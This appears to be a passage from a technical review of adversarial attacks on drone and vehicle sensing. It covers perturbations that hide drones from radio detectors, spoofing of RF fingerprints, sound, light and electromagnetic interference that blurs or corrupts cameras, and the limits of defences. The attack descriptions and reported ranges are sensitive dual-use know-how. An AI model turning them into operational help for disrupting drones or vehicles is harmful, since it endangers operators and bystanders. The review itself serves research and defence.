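Gazit and colleagues avoided much of the phase problem by attacking detectors that work on spectrograms. These ground-based systems draw boxes around each drone's transmissions. The attack aimed to hide one type of drone while the detector continued to report the others. Gazit and colleagues counted only a few earlier radio attacks that had been transmitted, all against modulation classifiers.

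The researchers recorded four types of drone in a shielded room and mixed the recordings in software so several drones appeared in the same band. They trained five detectors on the resulting spectrograms. For the attack, they optimised the I/Q samples of a universal perturbation. Earlier attacks often altered the spectrogram's pixels directly, but many such changes don't correspond to any signal a transmitter could send.

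In software tests at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, the white-box attack reduced average precision for the target drone from 0.90–0.98 to at most 0.08. Random noise of equal power changed it by no more than 0.01, so the attack was not simple jamming. The attack had less effect on average precision for the other three types of drone, where it stayed between 0.81 and 0.96.

The attack weakened when the attacker knew less. The table gives average precision for the target drone in software tests and the share of its signals that each detector missed in over-the-air tests.

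| Detector | No attack | White-box | Built on substitutes of all five designs | Built without this design | Missed over the air at 3, 5 and 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 100%, 100%, 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 71.5%, 100%, 100% |
| YOLOv11 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
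| Faster R-CNN | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 90.3%, 90.7%, 87.5% |

Without an attack, the detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the target's signals over the air.

The transmitted perturbation was the one built on substitutes of all five designs, so its greater damage over the air than in software is surprising. Differences between the two measures probably explain part of the gap. Average precision depends only on whether genuine signals score higher than false alarms. The miss rate counts every signal that scores below a fixed threshold of 0.4. If an attack lowered the scores of all genuine signals from 0.9 to 0.35 while false alarms stayed below 0.3, average precision would remain perfect, but the detector would miss every signal.

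Gazit and colleagues report over-the-air results with the attack and with no second transmission, but not with a random signal at the same power, which would have been a useful control. The software test makes it unlikely that power alone caused the misses, but a second transmitter in the room could still have affected the receiver in a way the software did not reproduce.

The results for the other drones indicate roughly how much the measurements vary between recordings. YOLOv11 missed 16.0% of these drones' signals at 5 m with the attack and 3.9% without it. But Faster R-CNN missed fewer during the attack than before it at all three distances, for example 6.9% instead of 14.7% at 3 m. The perturbation was not designed to improve detection, so differences of several percentage points may be due to chance.

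Hiding other types of drone was less reliable. With perturbations built on all the substitutes, average precision for the Mavic Air fell to 0.04 on YOLOv5 but only to 0.80 on Faster R-CNN. For the Mavic Pro it remained at 0.90 and 0.92 on the same two detectors, which suggests that the attack hardly worked, although Gazit and colleagues describe the results for other drones as typically similar. Their over-the-air tests targeted only the Mavic 2 Zoom.

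The physical test also left out most of the conditions that make drone detection difficult. The drones were switched on but not flying, and stayed at fixed distances in an office. The target used one predetermined channel, whereas a drone in use may change channels to avoid interference. Gazit and colleagues also adjusted the perturbation's strength to match software tests, which an attacker without access to the detector's receiver could not easily do. Because of this adjustment, the similar results at 3, 5 and 7 m do not show how the attack would weaken with distance.

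### Recognising individual transmitters

Some classifiers try to recognise an individual drone or radio, not just its type, by its radio fingerprint, which comes from small flaws in its electronics. Two devices of the same model differ only slightly, so these classifiers are probably especially easy to disrupt.

Ma and colleagues' results fit that expectation. They trained classifiers to distinguish ten low-power radios that use LoRa, a protocol for connected devices. A white-box perturbation 30 dB weaker than the signal, or a thousandth of its power, reduced one classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

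Impersonating a chosen device took more power than simply causing a misclassification. At the same strength, the classifier assigned only 21.3% of packets to the device the attacker had selected, a modest gain because one packet in ten already came from that device. The share rose to 71.6% with a perturbation 25 dB below the signal, and reached 98.9% only at 5 dB below, where the perturbation has almost a third of the signal's power. If a receiver uses fingerprints to admit trusted devices, an attacker can therefore cause a misidentification more easily than impersonate a particular device.

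When universal perturbations were strong enough, the classifier assigned every packet to the same device. It therefore still classified packets from that device correctly, which limited the attack's success rate to about 90% with ten devices.

Ma and colleagues attribute differences in transfer to how much two networks differ in design, but their results only partly support this. A perturbation computed on one convolutional network succeeded on 57.4% of packets against a slightly smaller version of that network, and on 81.2% against a recurrent network, which has a quite different design. The convolutional networks may have been harder to fool. As with the painted decals on vehicle roofs, similarity between two models does not reliably predict transfer.

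A universal perturbation that Ma and colleagues computed from recordings made in August and September 2022 worked about as well on recordings from late December and early January. In their most demanding test, which combined different devices, a different network, later days and no knowledge of the packets' timing, the perturbation still misled one classifier on 81.7% of packets.

That figure does not predict results in the field, because Ma and colleagues did not transmit the perturbation. They added it directly to the classifier's input, a spectrogram from which software had already removed most effects of the radio path. It remains unknown whether any real transmission could produce the same change after passing through the receiver and this processing. Earlier studies of the same task had other gaps. According to Ma and colleagues, one used signals sent through a cable, and another simulated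 fading but attacked a classifier that was only 61% accurate before the attack.

An attacker with access to the training data could instead plant a backdoor. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) examines this attack on modulation classifiers.

### Accuracy lost without an attacker

Radio fingerprints are fragile even when nobody interferes. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) traces this to three influences on the received signal, which can be written as

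$$x=g_j\big(h_{ij}(f_i(s))\big)$$

Here $s$ is the signal that transmitter $i$ is supposed to send, $f_i$ is the distortion from its own electronics, $h_{ij}$ is the effect of the path to receiver $j$, and $g_j$ is the distortion that the receiver adds. Only $f_i$ identifies the transmitter. But the classifier receives only $x$, so if the path and the receiver stay the same throughout training, it can learn the combined effect of $f_i$, $h_{ij}$ and $g_j$ without penalty.

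Radio-frequency fingerprint classifiers can lose accuracy when the recording environment or the receiver changes. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 85% to 9% when the training and test recordings came from different environments. It also cites a study in which small differences in the receiver's hardware reduced accuracy by about 20%.

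The passage of time seems to affect accuracy less when other conditions stay the same. Without an attack, Ma and colleagues' classifiers remained more than 92% accurate on recordings from different days. Their transmitters and receiver stood 2 m apart with a clear line of sight, and the software corrected for frequency offset, which can drift with temperature. A classifier that passes such a test may still fail if someone moves the receiver to another room.

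The fall from 85% to 9% in a new environment is almost as severe as the fall from 97.6% to 5.2% under Ma and colleagues' attack. If a classifier in the field begins to confuse transmitters, an operator cannot tell from the error rate alone whether an opponent is responsible. Receiver differences also cause problems for anyone who operates many small vehicles, because a model trained with one vehicle's receiver may do worse on another vehicle or after a repair.

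Modulation classifiers, too, lose accuracy when tested on a different data set from the one used to train them. Owfi and colleagues trained classifiers on the 2016 RadioML set and tested them on the 2018 set, using the seven modulations that appear in both. They also added attacks that were not used in training. A classifier trained only on clean signals was wrong 79.6% of the time, only 6.1 percentage points better than an untrained network, whose 85.7% error rate was the same as guessing among the seven modulations.

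With ten labelled examples of each modulation from the new set, the best combination of remedies greatly reduced the error rate, but only to 39.1%. The SNR range of the data suggests that the average includes signals buried in noise, in which case some errors were unavoidable.

The experiment does not separate the damage caused by the new data from that caused by the attack, because Owfi and colleagues did not report results on unaltered signals from the 2018 set. The change of data set was also larger than a change of location, since the input length and the simulation were different.

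### Classifiers on a moving vehicle

None of these experiments used a classifier on a moving vehicle. The receivers were stationary or simulated, and the researchers scored the classifier's labels but not how a vehicle or its operator used them. The experiments left several effects unmeasured, some of which would help the attacker and others hinder it.

A drone can receive signals from farther away as it climbs. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon is about $4.1\sqrt{h}$ kilometres for an antenna $h$ metres high, so climbing from 2 m to 100 m extends the horizon from about 6 km to 41 km and increases the area within it fiftyfold. Signals that never overlapped in the training recordings may then arrive together. Gazit and colleagues' spectrograms contained four types of drone, and Ma and colleagues recorded radios at close range in good conditions. In a crowded band, accuracy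 could fall even without an attack, and the other signals might also drown out a weak perturbation.

The vehicle's own motors, computer and video transmitter interfere with reception. They are all within centimetres of the receiving antenna, and their noise changes with speed and load. When a drone banks, its frame can block one transmitter and expose another, which changes the signal-to-perturbation ratio within a fraction of a second. A laboratory test at a constant 10 dB covers only one of the ratios that occur in flight.

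It is also unclear how long an error would last. A classifier that takes 128 samples at a million samples per second could produce about 7,800 labels per second, and a practical system would probably combine many of them before reporting a result. Errors that depend on the perturbation's phase would come and go as the vehicle moved, so combining labels might remove most of them. Gazit and colleagues' perturbation depends much less on phase, so its effect might persist even after labels are combined. No measurement from a moving receiver yet supports either expectation.

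The consequences of a wrong label depend on how the label is used. If a drone chooses its radio channel by classifying the signals around it, one wrong label could send it to a busier channel, where the next signals would be harder to classify. A brief error may have no effect if the label only appears on an operator's map. To distinguish the effects of an attack from those of natural changes in the signals, researchers would need to fly the same route with no added transmission, with random noise, and with an optimised perturbation of the same power as the noise, recording both the raw I/Q samples and the vehicle's response each time.

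## Laboratory interference with cameras, motion sensors and video links

An attacker can disturb the sensor or its wiring so that the network receives a wrong picture of an unaltered scene, whereas a printed pattern reaches the network through a camera that is working normally. Researchers have caused such disturbances with sound, light and electromagnetic interference, usually from a few centimetres away and at most from about 15 metres. Ordinary faults such as blur and lost video frames can have similar effects.

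### Sound that blurs a stabilised picture

Many cameras cancel shake by shifting the lens or the image sensor. They measure the shake with a gyroscope and an accelerometer, chips in which a tiny mass moves when the camera turns or accelerates. Sound at the mass's natural frequency also makes it vibrate, so the chip registers movement while the camera is still. The stabiliser then corrects for this false movement and blurs the picture.

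In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used this effect against object detectors. They searched for a blur that would hide an object, create a false one or change an object's label, using only the detector's labels and confidence scores. In software, they hid every object they tried from all five detectors.

For a test on real roads, the researchers mounted a smartphone in a moving car, with a loudspeaker about 10 cm away. They photographed each scene, calculated the blur on a remote computer and then recorded five seconds of video during the attack. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector made the intended mistake.

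| Scene | Hiding an object | Creating an object | Changing a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | 98.1% | 17.1% | 81.4% |
| City crossroads | 100% | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| Tunnel | 100% | 43.9% | 15.0% |
| Campus road | 95.2% | 37.9% | 21.7% |

Each figure comes from one 150-frame video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test is closer to four trials of each attack than to 600.

Hiding an object may take little optimisation. In a preliminary test, Ji and colleagues blurred a street picture with an ordinary image-editing filter. The detector's score for a car fell from 0.997 to 0.919 with slight blur, and with medium blur the detector missed the car. The road test had no control with an equally strong but unoptimised blur, so it is unclear how much the optimisation added. Making the detector report a particular object that isn't there, or mislabel a real one, depends more on finding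 the right blur, and those results varied much more between scenes.

The loudspeaker could make the phone's gyroscope register a false turn of 0.5 radians (29°) per second from up to 1.1 m away, although this took more power than at close range. The same effect at 11 m would take about a hundred times as much power as at 1.1 m because sound spreads out, and even more because air absorbs ultrasound.

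The blur also depends on the exposure time. If the stabiliser follows the false reading exactly, the centre of the picture smears by

$$s=f\,\omega\,T$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $\omega$ the false rate of turn in radians per second and $T$ the exposure time. For the camera in the earlier pixel calculation, with an 80° lens and a picture 640 pixels wide, $f$ is about 381. A false turn of 0.5 radians per second then causes a smear of about 6 pixels in a thirtieth of a second, but only 0.2 pixels in a thousandth, an exposure suited to bright sunlight. A camera without a stabiliser would not blur in this way at all. Ji and colleagues did not test a camera built into a vehicle.

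Later work has extended the idea to other models and combined it with printed patterns. *TPatch* describes a patch that takes effect only when sound blurs the picture. Sound cannot produce every kind of blur, so the patch's designers chose from those it can.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) models the blur in an attack on software that tracks several objects at once, assuming that the camera's stabiliser swings back and forth during the exposure. The stabiliser moves slowest at the ends of its path and, over complete swings, spends two thirds of the time more than halfway from the centre to either end, so the blur looks more like a double image than an even smear. The paper takes its physical limits from *Poltergeist* and reports that optical stabilisers typically reach the end of their travel at 1% to 3% of the image width, which is 6 to 19 pixels in the example picture.

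*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests systems that combine a car's cameras with radar, using four kinds of motion blur also inspired by *Poltergeist* (2021). Both papers rely on *Poltergeist* for the effect of the sound, so they add evidence about the networks but not about a loudspeaker's range.

### False obstacles made of light

Sound can also disturb the gyroscopes that keep a drone level, and a 2015 experiment showed that this could make a drone crash. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) gave the range of such attacks as about 10 cm and looked for one that worked from farther away. They targeted the stereo camera, a pair of lenses that many drones use to measure the distance to obstacles.

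The software finds the same point in the left and right pictures and measures its shift between them, called the disparity $D$. With focal length $f$ in pixels and the lenses a distance $b$ apart, the depth is

$$z=\frac{f\,b}{D}$$

Two bright lights can mislead this matching step if one dominates the left picture and the other the right, because the software may treat them as a single object. With a focal length $f$ of 381 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, a real object 4 m away has a disparity of about 11 pixels, while a false match with a disparity of 91 pixels makes an obstacle appear half a metre from the drone. Spots of light reflected inside the two lenses can cause the same error.

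The attack needs no gradient and no knowledge of the depth software. When Zhou and colleagues fed pictures from their attacks to three neural networks that estimate depth, the networks produced false obstacles in every case but one, where the network apparently smoothed the reflected spots away.

They then tested a commercial drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. The lights created a false depth reading from up to 15 m away at night and from 7 to 8 m by day. The drone reacts only to obstacles within 6 m, so some of these readings would not have affected its flight. At night, the false obstacle was close enough to trigger a reaction when the lights were up to 13 m away. When the lights were 14 and 15 m away, the false obstacle appeared more than 10 m from the drone.

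In one flight, the lights stopped the drone from 7 m away while the pilot was still commanding it to fly forwards. In another, the drone drifted off course while following a person. *FlyTrap* lists such attacks among the dangers to a drone once the patterned umbrella has drawn it closer.

The drone in *DoubleStar* flew at 1 metre per second, 2 to 3 metres above the ground. The attack still worked in snow, rain and wind, but Zhou and colleagues report that it can fail when the drone flies fast or high, or when the surrounding light exceeds 4,000 lux, the level in their daytime tests. In brighter light, the camera adjusts its exposure and the attacker's lights stand out less. Direct sunlight reaches about 100,000 lux, so the attack's daytime range applies to shade or a dull day.

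Zhou and colleagues also attacked a depth camera that combines stereo images with a projected infrared pattern. The false obstacle still appeared, possibly because the bright light also washed out the infrared pattern. This is weak evidence about combining different kinds of sensors, since both measurements were optical. The researchers did not test a combination with radar.

### Interference inside the camera

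A camera sends its picture line by line from the image sensor to a processor. In *GlitchHiker* (2023), Jiang, Ji and colleagues found that electromagnetic interference can corrupt lines during this transfer. In the camera they examined most closely, the processor discards a damaged line and writes the next one in its place.

Losing one line of an image can spoil the colours of many others. On a typical sensor, filters alternate between green and blue on one line and red and green on the next, and the processor works out the colours from this order. If a line is missing, the processor applies the wrong order to every line below it, and that part of the picture turns purple. If a second line goes missing farther down, the order is correct again from there, so only the band between the two missing lines is purple.

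Jiang and colleagues produced such bands in eight cameras, none of them on a drone. To measure the effect on object detectors, they pointed three of the cameras at a monitor showing 100 street pictures. The attack succeeded on 82.7% to 98.5% of pictures, depending on the detector.

A picture counts as a success in these rates if the detector misses, invents or mislabels even one object. If the detector has an independent 20% chance of losing each of six objects, it has a 74% chance of losing at least one. The rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a drone would lose the particular object it was following.

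The interference had a maximum range of 1.5 to 8 cm across the eight cameras, and about 30 cm in one test with a different antenna. A drone flying past at 15 metres per second would be within 30 cm of a fixed point for at most 0.04 seconds, or about one video frame. In a test inside a car, the researchers attached their device to the back of a dashboard camera. An attacker could plausibly do this to an unattended vehicle, but not to a drone in flight.

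Causing a particular error was harder. The researchers hid a chosen truck and changed a traffic light into a stop sign under ideal conditions. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would also have to obtain the camera's pictures, calculate the interference in real time and synchronise it with the camera.

Other researchers add a false image instead of removing lines. They exploit charge-coupled device (CCD) sensors, which move the electric charge from each pixel along a shared path before measuring it. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) explains that the sensor cannot distinguish charge produced by light from charge caused by interference along that path.

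In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed this into a way of inserting chosen shapes and colours into pictures from 15 CCD cameras. They added images of cars and people to 60 dark scenes, and three detectors identified the false cars in 97% to 100% of cases and the false people every time. They ran the case studies from 7 cm away, and in a separate test the effect weakened steadily as the distance increased to 60 cm.

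Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in cameras with complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) sensors, which dominate consumer products, so the method threatens few ordinary drone cameras at present. Other interference can affect CMOS sensors, as the lost lines in *GlitchHiker* show. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report another, previously undocumented effect in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. It occurs before the camera digitizes the picture, so digital checks for transmission errors would not catch it.

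Much of this research identifies vulnerabilities one device at a time. *SoK* (2026), a review of electromagnetic attacks, calls for more theory and for defences that also suit future devices. Better theory might help predict whether an effect found in a dashboard camera would also occur on a drone, which has different wiring and shielding.

### Blur, compression and lost frames

A drone's images can deteriorate without an attack because the camera shakes, dirt collects on the lens, and the motors and video transmitter produce electrical noise. Jiang and colleagues started from purple bands that owners of phones and hobby cameras had reported long before anyone caused them deliberately. A purple band in a drone's video is therefore poor evidence of an attack.

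Researchers usually measure the effect of such faults by adding them to test images at several strengths and comparing the detector's accuracy with its normal accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* includes three ordinary blurs that imitate dust or dirt on the lens, alongside motion blurs modelled on acoustic attacks.

Accuracy losses measured on road images do not carry over directly to drones, because objects seen from the air often appear much smaller. With the example camera, a car 1.8 m wide covers about 69 pixels at 10 m, so a 7-pixel smear across its width makes it look about 10% wider. A person 0.5 m wide covers only about 4 pixels at 50 m, so the same smear makes the person look almost three times as wide.

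The Dutch test on military vehicles showed that random noise does little harm when it is as weak as an optimised alteration. Noise on a failing video link can be stronger, and once it hides the object completely, no detector can recover the missing detail from that frame.

Compression also removes detail, because it discards fine differences between neighbouring pixels to reduce the amount of data. This matters most for small objects. In the example picture, a 4.5 m car at 200 m is only about 9 pixels long, so strong compression could remove most of what distinguishes it from a patch of road.

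Compressed video is also sensitive to lost data. Most frames contain only the changes since an earlier frame, so an error can remain visible until the next complete picture arrives. Suppose that each frame takes $n$ packets of data, that the link loses a share $p$ of packets at random, and that every $K$th frame is complete. Without error correction, the average share of undamaged frames is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-p)^{nk}$$

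A small loss of data can cause a large loss of usable video. If each frame takes ten packets and only one frame in every 30 is a complete picture, losing 1% of packets leaves 30% of the frames undamaged. This estimate is pessimistic, because real links often repair or resend lost packets and damage may affect only part of the picture.

When whole frames are lost, a tracker has to find its object again after the gap. In the example picture, a vehicle crossing the view at 15 metres per second, 50 m from the camera, moves about 4 pixels between frames. If ten consecutive frames are missing, it moves about 42 pixels between the last frame received and the next, and may then be outside the region that the tracker searches.

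### On board or at the operator's station

A bad video link can affect a model only if the model runs somewhere other than on the drone. A model on the drone receives the camera's picture before the drone transmits it, so lost packets and radio noise on the link do not change its input. In the follow systems in *FlyTrap*, for example, the camera, tracker and distance control are all on the drone.

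A model at the operator's station receives the picture after compression and transmission. The station can run a larger model than the drone can and give a person time to check the result, but the larger model cannot reliably restore detail lost on the way. Its output also arrives late. If the total delay is half a second, a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 metres before a steering command based on the picture reaches it.

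Some systems divide the work between the ground and the vehicle. For example, an operator may select an object on the video and an onboard tracker then follows it, so a poor link can spoil the selection but not the tracking. Motion blur, false obstacles and interference inside the camera affect the picture before it reaches either the ground computer or the onboard one.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

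Optimised inputs have deceived models outside the laboratory in only three of these experiments, which used Du and colleagues' printed patterns, the *FlyTrap* umbrella and Ji and colleagues' loudspeaker, which was inside the car. Printed patches failed in the Mojave Desert. *DoubleStar* worked on a flying drone outdoors, but it relied on the geometry of stereo vision instead of an optimised input.

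Plain degradation is much more widely documented in actual use. Experts surveyed by UNN say recognition was moved onto the drone partly because jamming cut pilots off from their video. But reports of lost video rarely include measurements of a detector's accuracy, so the evidence that degradation is common is much stronger than the evidence about how much of it a given network can tolerate.

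## Tests of defences for vision and radio models

The easiest way to test a defence is to run existing attacks against it and count how many fail. This usually overstates how well the defence works, because the attacks were not designed to get past it. The receiver filter in Wen and colleagues' radio experiment, for example, cut the success of four standard attacks by more than half but barely affected an attack designed to get past it. A stricter test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed against the specific defence. It also measures how much the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and how much processing time it adds on the vehicle's computer. Few of the defences below have been tested in all of these ways.

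### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. In each round, software first looks for the alteration that does the current network the most harm, then adjusts the network to withstand it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack described at the start of the report, and the outer part is ordinary training. If the attack takes ten steps, each round needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. This extra work happens before the flight, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

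A network trained against one kind of attack mainly learns to resist that kind. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a modulation classifier against projected gradient descent, a common attack that takes repeated small steps. The classifier's accuracy was about 64% on unaltered signals, judging by the comparison they give, but fell to 30% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

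Adversarial training can also make a network worse at its ordinary task, which would affect a drone on every flight. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on unaltered images fell by up to 20%, and one hardened object detector whose average precision fell by 36%.

A shortage of data is a further difficulty. Researchers often study robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images, but someone who adapts an aerial detector to a particular site may have only a few hundred labelled images. Wang and colleagues designed ARMOR, a method of training car detectors, for sites with fewer than 1,000 labelled images.

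ARMOR first trains the detector normally on pictures from the site. It then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the visible parts of each car instead of its surroundings. Finally, it adds the original pictures back to the training set, because a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes might learn to report anything that isn't black. No step requires computing an attack or adding labels.

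Random patches may help mainly by training the detector to recognise a car whose roof is partly covered. That alone could be useful, because a random roof pattern reduced the detector's confidence by 29% in Woo and Lee's software tests.

Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR against patches made without knowledge of the defence and against adaptive patches optimised on the defended detector. With ARMOR, average confidence stayed above 0.90 on unaltered images and was up to 0.32 higher under attack than with the best competing defences. They report that the improvement held for printed patches.

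The effect of a 0.32 gain depends on the starting point. With a threshold of 0.50, a rise from 0.40 to 0.72 would let the detector find a car it had missed, but a rise from 0.10 to 0.42 would not. The main experiments used a stationary camera above a street, with a single patch on the roof and no partly hidden cars. Woo and Lee recommend that adversarial training include patterns both on vehicles and on the ground around them, because the two affect different features. Blacked-out backgrounds might make a detector less sensitive to ground patterns, but the attacks on ARMOR used only roof patches.

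### Finding and removing a patch

Other defences, several of which Wang and colleagues review, clean the picture before it reaches the detector. Segment and Complete trains a second network to find patches, but attackers can develop new patches against that network too. Jedi looks for areas with unusual entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are, but its users have to estimate the right threshold. A later method, PAD, combines two other statistical signs of a patch and outperformed both earlier methods. Ordinary JPEG compression offers little protection because printed patches are smooth enough to survive it.

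Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, developed a cleaning method for small computers. They tested it on Nvidia's Jetson Orin and Orin Nano, which belong to the family of modules that investigators found in Russian drones. PatchBlock divides a picture into small windows and measures how much the pixel values in one window reveal about those in the neighbouring windows. This quantity is called mutual information:

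$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero if the two sets of values are independent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found unusually high values where a patch was present.

An isolation forest, a group of decision trees, then picks out the windows that differ most from the rest. Each tree repeatedly splits the windows into two groups, and an unusual window ends up alone after fewer splits. The software breaks each suspicious window into simple component patterns and weakens or drops some of them, which removes much of the patch's effect.

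The PatchBlock paper reports that the defence recovered up to 77% of a model's accuracy, with minimal loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 77% figure comes from a test with a patch designed to fool image classifiers, not detectors. The detection tests used pictures of people, and none of the listed data sets consists of aerial images.

PatchBlock might have more trouble with aerial pictures, because it always treats a fixed share of the windows as suspicious, even when there is no patch. In a picture of a plain field, the most unusual window may well be the one containing the vehicle.

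Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the attacker knows PatchBlock and accept that an adaptive attack may reduce its benefit. However, the patches they list for their tests are established designs that don't take PatchBlock into account. To get past it, a patch would also have to look statistically ordinary. This might weaken the patch, but measuring by how much requires an adaptive test.

### Masks that guarantee a result

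A certified defence covers every attack within its stated bound, including attacks not yet invented. For patches, the bound usually limits their number and size.

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence for image classifiers, moves a blank mask across the picture so that at least one position covers the whole adversarial patch. It classifies every masked copy and accepts the label if all the copies agree. If a copy disagrees with the majority, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to that copy and tries it in every position. If the label never changes, the first mask probably covers the patch, so PatchCleanser adopts that label. The defence is guaranteed to work on pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks.

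ObjectSeeker applies a similar idea to object detectors. It divides the image along horizontal and vertical lines, blanks out one side at a time, runs the detector on the rest and combines the boxes. If a patch lies beside a car, at least one masked image should show the car without the patch.

A patch on the car is harder to remove in this way. A mask that extends from one side of the picture far enough to hide a patch in the middle of the roof also hides more than half of the car. At 50 m, a 4.5 m car is about 34 pixels long in the example camera's picture, so the detector would have to recognise the car from fewer than 17 pixels of its length. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which ObjectSeeker failed against large or multiple patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) also lists DetectorGuard, a 2021 method with a proof of robustness against patches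 that hide objects.

### A worked example of randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide a proof that small changes spread over the whole input will not change the output label. Software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and reports the label that the classifier gives most often. A slightly altered input produces almost the same mixture of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label can shift only a little.

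Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. No alteration smaller than the certified radius can then change the result:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. For $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so the radius is $0.125\times2.56=0.32$.

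This guarantee is very small for a picture with pixel values between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, an alteration of size $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$, so the certificate doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch.

The measure suits radio better, because the sum of squares corresponds to a signal's energy. A run of 128 I/Q samples with an average power of 1 has an energy of 128. The largest perturbation within the radius has an energy of about 0.1, so it is 31 dB weaker than the signal.

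The universal perturbations in Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment were only 10 dB weaker than the signal. For the guarantee to cover them with the same share of votes, the standard deviation of the added noise, $\sigma$, would have to rise to about 2.8. That noise would be 12 dB stronger than the signal, and a modulation classifier would do little better than chance.

Speed is another obstacle. A thousand model runs of 5 milliseconds each take 5 seconds, but a camera at 20 frames per second leaves 50 milliseconds per frame, enough for ten runs. Even if all ten give the same label, they show with 95% confidence only that $p_A$ is above 74%, which reduces the radius to 0.16. At 99.9% confidence, the radius falls below 0.001.

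Chen and Chu conclude that certification in general needs too much computing to use in flight, but is suitable for analysing pictures afterwards. It therefore wouldn't stop a drone from making a wrong turn.

### Several networks

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, in the hope that an input altered to fool one won't fool the others. Chen and Chu describe two such defences from 2023 for aerial vision. One averaged the outputs of several detectors without retraining them. Chen and Chu also cite a 2017 warning that an ensemble may not resist attacks much better than its members do.

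Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, combined 15 copies of a modulation classifier, each trained from different random starting values. They average the probabilities that the copies give to each label, and use the disagreement between the copies to estimate how uncertain the average is:

$$\bar p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{S^2}{B}}$$

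Here $\bar p$ is the average probability, $B$ the number of copies, $S^2$ the variance between them and $z$ a constant set by the chosen confidence level. Because $B$ is in the denominator, the interval narrows as copies are added, even if they disagree as much as before. It would be half as wide with 60 copies as with 15. A narrow interval therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the copies agree.

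The ensemble was about as accurate as a single network on unaltered signals and clearly more accurate under attack. The perturbation was strong, with about three times the power of the background noise in one test. A signal 10 dB above the noise was therefore only about 5 dB above the perturbation.

The attack was weak, however. Yang and Sahay used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, and their formula calculates the perturbation from a single network's loss. If they attacked the ensemble this way, the other 14 copies faced a transferred attack. An adaptive attacker would optimise against the average of all 15.

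The experiment also does not show whether disagreement between the copies could warn of an attack. Yang and Sahay examined interval width on unaltered signals, where their method gave wider intervals for wrong labels than a competing method did. For attacked signals, they report only accuracy.

### Visible, infrared and other sensors

Several networks that share one camera can all fail when something deceives it. Chen and Chu describe their earlier method, which combines detections from several sensors, weights each sensor according to the weather, and then confirms the result a second time. They report that, under attack, it did better than a single sensor. They group it with human checks among the post-flight methods, which improve accuracy but take time.

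No simple voting rule for two sensors protects equally well against hidden vehicles and false detections. If the system reports a vehicle when either sensor detects one, an attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide a vehicle but only one to create a false detection. If both sensors must agree, the reverse is true.

A network that takes both images as one input has a different weakness. The second sensor makes an attack harder, but a large enough change to one image can still outweigh the other. Suppose the linear classifier from the start of the report now has 10,000 visible-light pixels and 10,000 infrared pixels, and each set contributes +2 to the score, for a total of +4. Changing every visible-light pixel by 0.03 lowers the score by 3, and the classifier still reports a vehicle. A change of 0.05 lowers it by 5 and reverses the answer, even though the infrared image is unaltered.

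An attack can also target both sensors, as the CDUPatch and MEC-Patch patterns do, though MEC-Patch has been shown to deceive combined detectors only in simulations. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with bright lights, an infrared depth camera also reported a false obstacle. Sensors that rely on different physical effects should be harder to deceive together, but each one adds weight and uses power, and a small drone has limited capacity for both.

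### Cleaning a radio signal

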